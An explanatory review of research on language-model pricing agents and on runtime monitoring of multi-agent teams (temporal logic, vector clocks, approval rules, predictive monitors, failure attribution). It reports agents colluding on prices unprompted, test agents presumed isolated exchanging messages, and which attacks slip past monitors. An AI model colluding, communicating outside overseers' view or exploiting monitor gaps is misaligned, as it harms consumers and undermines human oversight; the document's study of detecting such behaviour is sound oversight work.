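Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language-model agents can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents did so quickly and without communicating, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes another test in which the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into an agent's reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher afterwards, so fear of retaliation is probably part of the cause.

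The size of the effect also depends on the model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured a price elevation of 57% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for DeepSeek-R1 when identical agents placed a high value on future profits.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way a seller sets up its agent can matter even more. In the paper's main market, all customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie share the customers equally, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. The table shows consumers' share of the total gain from trade.

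| Sellers | Consumers' share |
|---|---|
| Agents that name a price every round and see the full history, including rivals' prices | 15% |
| Agents that set price probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds from a summary of their own results | 95% |
| One agent that updates every 25 rounds, against a standard learning algorithm | 72–84% |

In the last case, the agent kept prices fairly low but earned over 70% of the sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. Sellers therefore have a reason to adopt such agents even when prices stay low.

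Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the setup at a time in a second market, where the products differed, to find out which features mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the price elevation. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

Hiding information from pricing agents doesn't reliably protect customers, though. In one 300-round run of the main market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Late in the run, the average price was 0.26, compared with about 0.11 under competition and a maximum of 0.36. A similar pair of agents that could see rival prices settled at about 0.36. Each result comes from a single run, so it doesn't indicate how often such outcomes occur.

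Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need detailed price records from the deployed system, and that examining an agent's prompt and underlying model isn't enough. Hartline and colleagues' audit uses such records. It also targets the reasoning seen in the high-price markets. Agents there often wrote that a profitable price cut might lead the rival to lower its prices later, and they sometimes rejected the cut for that reason. Two agents that tie at the maximum price share the customers, so either could nearly double its profit for that round by charging slightly less, which makes their calibrated regret almost as large as their profit.

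Applying the audit to these agents would be harder. An agent that sets one price each round gives every other price a probability of zero, so its pessimistic regret will usually be high even if it charges a competitive price. Its operator would have to make it sometimes charge random prices. Hartline and colleagues' proof that this does little harm covers algorithms with vanishing regret, and nobody has proved that language models have this property. A rival agent might also react to a random low price as if it were the start of a price war, and the audit would then push prices down.

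## Monitoring teams of language-model agents while they run

Hartline and colleagues' audit examines a seller's records after customers have paid, but some mistakes do too much harm to be found that late. Suppose a company uses three language-model agents to handle its bills, with one requesting payments, another checking the requests, and a third sending the money. To stop a payment that nobody approved, the company needs a program that tracks the agents' actions as they happen.

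*Runtime verification* checks a running system against written rules, using a program called a monitor. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) presents it as a complement to proving in advance that a system is correct. Such proofs usually need a complete and accurate model of the system, which nobody has for a language model, whereas a monitor needs only the agents' observable behaviour.

### From a rule to a verdict

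The company's rule is "no payment without an earlier approval of the same amount". In *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events, it reads

□ ∀a ( pay(a) → ♦ approved(a) ).

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every amount a", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point". Each time an event occurs, the monitor adds it to its trace and computes a verdict on the run so far.

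| Event | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requester asks for $500 | undecided | There has been no payment yet |
| Approver approves $500 | undecided | There has been no payment yet |
| Payer sends $500 | undecided | This payment is fine, but a later one might not be |
| Workflow closes | holds | No more payments can follow |

If the payer had sent $550, the verdict would have changed to "fails" at that event, and no later event could have reversed it. A rule that forbids something can be broken at any point in the run, but the monitor can't confirm that the rule held until the run ends.

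A rule that requires an action, such as "the payer answers every request", can be violated during a run only if it sets a deadline. The monitor starts a countdown at each request and reports a failure if no answer arrives before it ends. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that advances a watchdog counter while a verdict is inconclusive. When it detects a violation, the monitor pauses the agent, undoes the action or alerts a person.

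The monitor can check each event without rereading the trace. For the diamond, it stores one true-or-false value per amount, which becomes true at the first approval and stays true. If the approver can withdraw an approval, the monitor instead checks "approved, and not withdrawn since". This is true if the current event is an approval, or if it was true after the previous event and the current event isn't a withdrawal.

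Under this rule, one $500 approval still permits any number of $500 payments, including payments for other invoices. The designer would have to add the invoice number to the rule and limit each approval to one payment.

### When events happen on different computers

The table works only if the agents' records agree on the order of events. If the three agents run on different computers, their clocks may show different times. Suppose the payer sends the money at 10:00:03 and the approver approves at 10:00:06, but the approver's clock is five seconds slow and records 10:00:01. A monitor that sorts events by recorded time will put the approval before the payment.

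Accurate clocks don't fully solve the problem. The approver might send its approval at 10:00:01, and the payer might not receive it until 10:00:05. If the payer sends the money at 10:00:03, it hasn't received the approval and would have paid even if the approver had refused. The rule should therefore count an approval as "earlier" only if it could have influenced the payment.

This relation is called *causal order*. Event A comes causally before event B if the same agent did A and then B, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from A to B. Two events with no chain between them have no causal order, even if their timestamps differ.

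Agents can track causal order with *vector clocks*. Each agent keeps a list with one number per agent, showing how many of that agent's events it could know about. It adds 1 to its own number at every event and attaches the list to every message. When it receives a message, it compares its list with the attached one and keeps the larger number in each position before adding 1 to its own. The lists below give the numbers for the requester, approver and payer.

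| Event | Vector clock afterwards |
|---|---|
| Requester sends the request | (1, 0, 0) |
| Approver receives it | (1, 1, 0) |
| Approver approves | (1, 2, 0) |
| Approver sends the approval | (1, 3, 0) |
| Payer receives it | (1, 3, 1) |
| Payer sends the money | (1, 3, 2) |

When the payer pays, its list has a 3 in the approver's position, so the approval, which was the approver's second event, is in the payment's causal past. If the payer had paid before the message arrived, its list would have been (0, 0, 1), and the monitor could have ruled out any influence of the approval on the payment.

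Vector clocks track only the messages that the system records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that test agents assumed to be isolated had been found exchanging messages in July, so isolation also needs checking.

### Causal Past Logic

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, builds causal order into the rules themselves. The logic adds an operator, written @, that refers to the latest event of another agent that the deciding agent could know about. In the payment workflow, the payer could check this condition before sending money:

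@Approver.invoice = invoice ∧ @Approver.amount = amount ∧ @Approver((status ≠ withdrawn ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = approved).

The first two parts check that the approver's latest visible decision concerns the same invoice and amount. The S stands for "since", so the last part requires an approval with no withdrawal after it. The approver sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new invoice, so an approval of the previous invoice doesn't carry over.

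Each agent evaluates its own conditions, with no central log. Every message carries the sender's vector clock, the truth value of each part of every condition at the latest known event of each agent, and any variables the conditions mention. The receiving agent then does the following:

1. It compares the message's vector clock with its own, and copies the truth values and variables for every agent on which the message is more up to date.
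2. It merges the two clocks and adds 1 to its own count.
3. It updates its own variables and re-evaluates every part of every condition.
4. If it has a decision to make, it uses the result to choose the next step, such as paying or asking a person.

An old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information, because its clock is behind. Bollig proves that the value each agent computes always matches the formal meaning of the condition, and checks the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

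The guarantee concerns what the agent could know. In Bollig's example, an agent merges a software change because it has seen the tests pass, while a message reporting a later failure is still on its way. The condition is true, but a central monitor that sorted messages by sending time would have blocked the merge. Similarly, the payer could send money after the approver has withdrawn its approval but before the message saying so arrives. A company that can't accept this would have to make the payer ask for a final confirmation and wait for it.

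Bollig measured the method's processing time and the data it adds to messages, but not how many violations it catches in working teams. With four agents and the full condition for merging software, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate series with 16 elementary conditions, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes and the time to process a received message from 0.15 to 0.56 milliseconds. The heaviest case, with 8 agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, took about 3 milliseconds and added about 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and sending the messages, but they are much shorter than a language model's response time.

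Writing the conditions correctly may be harder than running them. Bollig asked a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra to write two small workflows from plain English descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked, but in one run the agent first put the "since" condition in the wrong place, so it applied to the wrong agent's history. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake. Neither task required the condition to distinguish between cases, as the payer must distinguish between invoices.

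### Approval rules on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules much like the company's by replaying thousands of recorded runs, without running any agent. Each run records a single agent using tools. The sources include AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. AgentDojo contains office and banking tasks, some with hostile instructions planted in the data the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful action. R-Judge contains records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

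The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. They ran the rules in MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic.

| Records | Detected | Missed | Falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 577 (29.9%) | 36 of 123 normal runs (29.3%) |
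| STAC | 347 of 483 harmful chains (71.8%) | 136 (28.2%) | no normal runs to test |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) | 230 (76.4%) | 44 of 270 safe records (16.3%) |

Two other monitors, one with a verified algorithm and one that uses a different method, flagged the same 347 chains in STAC, so the misses come from the rules and the records rather than from software faults. According to the paper, the missed STAC chains end in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar.

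A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for automatic blocking. If 10 runs in 1,000 were successful attacks, the monitor would flag about 7 of them along with 290 normal runs, so only about one flagged run in 42 would be a real attack. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules only to select runs for human review, but people would still have to review almost a third of all runs.

Alarms can also come too late to prevent harm. In AgentDojo, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. When the alarm comes only at the final call, there is no time to react unless the monitor can hold the call until it finishes checking it.

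These results provide little evidence about approval rules themselves, because the AgentDojo records contain no approvals. Each run has a single user message, at the start, so the user can't approve an action the agent proposes later. A rule such as "no transfer without an earlier approval" therefore flags every transfer. The researchers also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where agents must ask before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of these runs, compared with 0.6% of the STAC chains. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so a useful test of how many attacks the rules detect would need runs with both approvals and attacks.

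Rules that use more of the history did better. In the banking tasks, the original rule for moving money flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 11 of 25 normal runs. A replacement rule, which flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared in the earlier account data, flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 6 of the 25 normal runs. Twenty-five runs are too few to compare false-alarm rates reliably, but across 700 normal banking runs from many models, the new rule raised 75 fewer false alarms. It still detected nearly as many attacks.

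### Combining monitors

Different rules can need different kinds of monitor. For example, checking the order of approvals and payments requires temporal logic, but a program that reads text is needed to check whether a report contains a password. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that lets different monitors supervise the same agents.

AgenticRV collects events from workflow software, tool calls and messages between agents, and converts them to a common format. It gives each monitor only the fields it needs, then translates every result into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error". A policy set by the operator turns these results into a decision. The operator also has to choose whether to allow or block an action when a monitor times out or can't reach a result. Blocking is safer but can hold up the work.

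Ferrando separates attempts from completed actions. Suppose the payer tries to send $500 without approval and the system blocks it. A monitor that checks the rule against every attempt records a violation, and its verdict stays "fails" for the rest of the run. If the system blocks payments whenever the verdict is "fails", it will also block a later payment with proper approval. AgenticRV can instead check each new request against completed approvals and payments only. The blocked attempt stays in the log for auditors but doesn't block later requests.

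The main test used a workflow that repairs a fault and then sends a report outside the company. One monitor checked for recent approval and a recent backup before the repair, and used a label to tell whether the report contained secrets. The other monitor read the report's destination and text.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
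| None | 6 | 0 |
| Approval monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The approval monitor missed a report sent to a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed a repair made without approval and another whose approval was too old.

Another test shows that the monitors depend on complete records. It included six unsafe requests and two safe ones, with approvals coming from one system and reports going out through another. With events from both systems, AgenticRV handled all eight requests correctly. When Ferrando removed the labels linking each event to an incident, AgenticRV let through a report about one incident based on an approval for another. When the approval monitor saw only the reporting system's events, it found no approvals and blocked both safe reports.

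Ferrando designed these small tests, which use scripted actions, to exercise the system, so the perfect scores don't predict its accuracy in ordinary use. The overhead was low, although the monitors used to measure it answered immediately without doing any real checking. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight.

AgenticRV can guarantee prevention only if every action passes through a checkpoint that can hold it back. The checkpoint must also check and release the action in a single step. Otherwise, if two payers check an approval for one payment at the same moment, both may find it unused and send the money. Ferrando also assumes that a central system delivers events in the right order, an assumption Bollig's method avoids. If the company deals with a supplier's agent, AgenticRV can record the messages but can't see or control what happens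 inside that agent.

### Monitors that predict

By the time an agent breaks a rule, it may be too late to do anything. Predictive monitors therefore estimate the chance of a future violation and raise an alarm when it gets too high. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a *Markov chain* from recorded runs. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for every move from one state to the next, where the probabilities depend only on the current state.

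Suppose the payment team passes through a "delegation" state, where the requester hands over a bill, and sometimes a "retry" state, where a payment has bounced and the payer tries again.

| From | Success | Retry | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Retry | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Let r be the chance that a run now in the retry state ends in a violation. The violation comes next with probability 0.1. With probability 0.2, the team retries again and faces the same risk, r. So r = 0.1 + 0.2r, which gives r = 0.125, or 12.5%. At delegation, the risk is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.125, or 3%. If the company sets the limit at 10%, the monitor raises no alarm at delegation but raises one at the first retry.

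In 1,000 runs, the team would reach the retry state in about 80. About 10 of these would end in a violation, and 70 would finish safely without help. Another 20 runs would go straight from delegation to a violation with no alarm. The monitor would thus warn of a third of the violations, and seven in eight of its alarms would be unnecessary. A limit of 2% would cover all the violations, but it would also raise an alarm in every run.

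ProbGuard builds its chain before deployment. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts the moves between states in recorded runs. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability is too low, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

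AgentGuard, which *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists among the systems for checking agents at runtime, learns a *Markov decision process* while the agent works. This model has separate probabilities for each action available in a state. In the retry state, for example, sending the payment again and asking a person for help could carry different risks. Learning during operation lets the model follow changes in the agents' behaviour, but involves the same trade-off between speed and noise as the statistical tests of a counterpart.

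Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and simulated household robots. Neither test involved a team of language-model agents, and the driving software didn't use a language model. In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard always gave a warning before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. When it raised an alarm only if the chance of staying safe fell below 30%, it gave no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. With a limit of 70%, warnings came between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead.

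The household agent used GPT-4o-mini. When ProbGuard added warnings to its prompt, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.4% and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent outright cut unsafe behaviour by 93.6% but left more tasks unfinished than the warnings did. Checking took less than 50 milliseconds per step for the household agent and about 100 for the car.

### Too many states and too few examples

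A team has many more possible states than a single agent. Five agents with ten states each have 100,000 (10⁵) joint states. If each joint state requires 185 observations, the number calculated earlier from Hoeffding's inequality, a monitor would need 18.5 million observations even if the team visited every state equally often. Modeling each agent separately takes only 50 states, but the monitor would then miss dangers that arise from a combination of agents' states, such as the payer sending money while the approver is withdrawing its approval.

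Violations are rare in a team that works well, so there is least data on the moves that lead to them. In 1,000 runs of the payment example, the team would be in the retry state about 100 times and go from there to a violation about 10 times. The estimated probability of going from retry to a violation could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. The calculated risk at retry would then lie between 5% and 20%, so the company couldn't tell whether the risk was above the 10% limit.

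With only 30 runs, the team would reach the retry state about three times, probably without a violation. Simple counting would then put the chance of a violation there at zero. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding 1 to the count of every possible move. After three visits and no violations, the estimate is 1 in 6, or about 17%. This estimate is cautious, but it mostly reflects the lack of data.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to guarantee an accurate risk estimate. In driving, where the car stays in the same state for long stretches, the formula contains a factor of more than 100 trillion. They used a weaker guarantee for driving, but acknowledge that their 30 recorded runs per scenario were far too few even for that. The driving results therefore show that a rough model can give useful warnings, but not that its probabilities are correct.

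In a Markov chain, the estimated risk also depends only on the current state, not on the steps that led to it. In the payment example, the risk is 12.5% at both the first retry and the fifth, although a payment on its fifth retry is probably more suspicious. The designer can add a state for each number of retries, but this leaves less data for each state.

### Rules and judgements that can be wrong

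A monitor enforces only the requirements it is given, and people usually write those in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safety rules for agents. On one benchmark, language models translated planning problems into a formal language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A mistranslated rule is hard to notice because the monitor still runs and reports that the rule holds.

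Agents can fail to complete tasks safely even when a monitor blocks most of their unsafe actions. In another study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating. Still, the result suggests that a company should count the bills its agents pay correctly as well as the bad payments the monitor stops.

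Some rules depend on what a text means. If the approver writes "fine by me once they fix the date", the monitor has to determine whether that is an approval. Temporal logic can't do this, so the designer would have to use another language model, which can also be wrong. Most of the harm in R-Judge lies in what the agent wrote, which is probably why the five approval rules caught so few of its unsafe records.

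Suppose the payer relies on two text detectors, each of which wrongly reports an approval 5% of the time, and pays only if both report one. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time. But two detectors based on similar models may make errors on the same sentences, and the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 5%. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper limits such as this 5%, which hold however the detectors' errors are related. Their method still needs a reliable error rate for each detector.

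A monitor can also report its uncertainty. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, use four verdicts instead of three, so an uncertain detector can mark an action as suspect without definitively rejecting it. They tested this on simulated missions.

### Finding the agent responsible

When a payment goes wrong despite the monitor, the company has to find out which agent to fix, a task called *failure attribution*. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure. If the requester asks for $5,500 instead of $550, and the approver then lets it through and the payer sends it, the requester made the decisive error.

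Researchers test attribution methods on failed runs that people have already analysed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the two usual scores. *Agent-level accuracy* is the share of failures for which a method identifies the right agent, and *step-level accuracy* is the share for which it identifies the exact step. Some tests also accept a step close to the right one.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared methods on Who&When, a widely used benchmark, and found that all of them were much better at naming the agent responsible for a failure than at finding the step where the error occurred. Part of this difference arises because a run has more steps than agents. With three agents and 60 steps, a random guess names the right agent a third of the time and the right step less than 2% of the time. The paper's own method,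 which models how an error spreads from agent to agent, had the best step-level accuracy but did less well at naming the agent in some of the longer runs. DCFA, which graphs how the agents' actions depend on one another, improved step-level accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

Vector clocks could help here by ruling out events outside the causal past of the bad payment, since those can't have contributed to it through any recorded message. The company would still have to choose among the remaining possible causes.

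More than one answer may also be reasonable. In the $5,500 case, someone could fairly blame the approver, whose job was to catch such mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes and that tests with a single correct answer make language models look worse at attribution than they are. When the researchers asked a model the same question several times, with settings that made its answers vary, the range of answers resembled the disagreement among human experts. A ranked list of possible causes may therefore be more useful to the company than a single name. The company could correct the requester's mistake and also make the approver compare each amount with the invoice.
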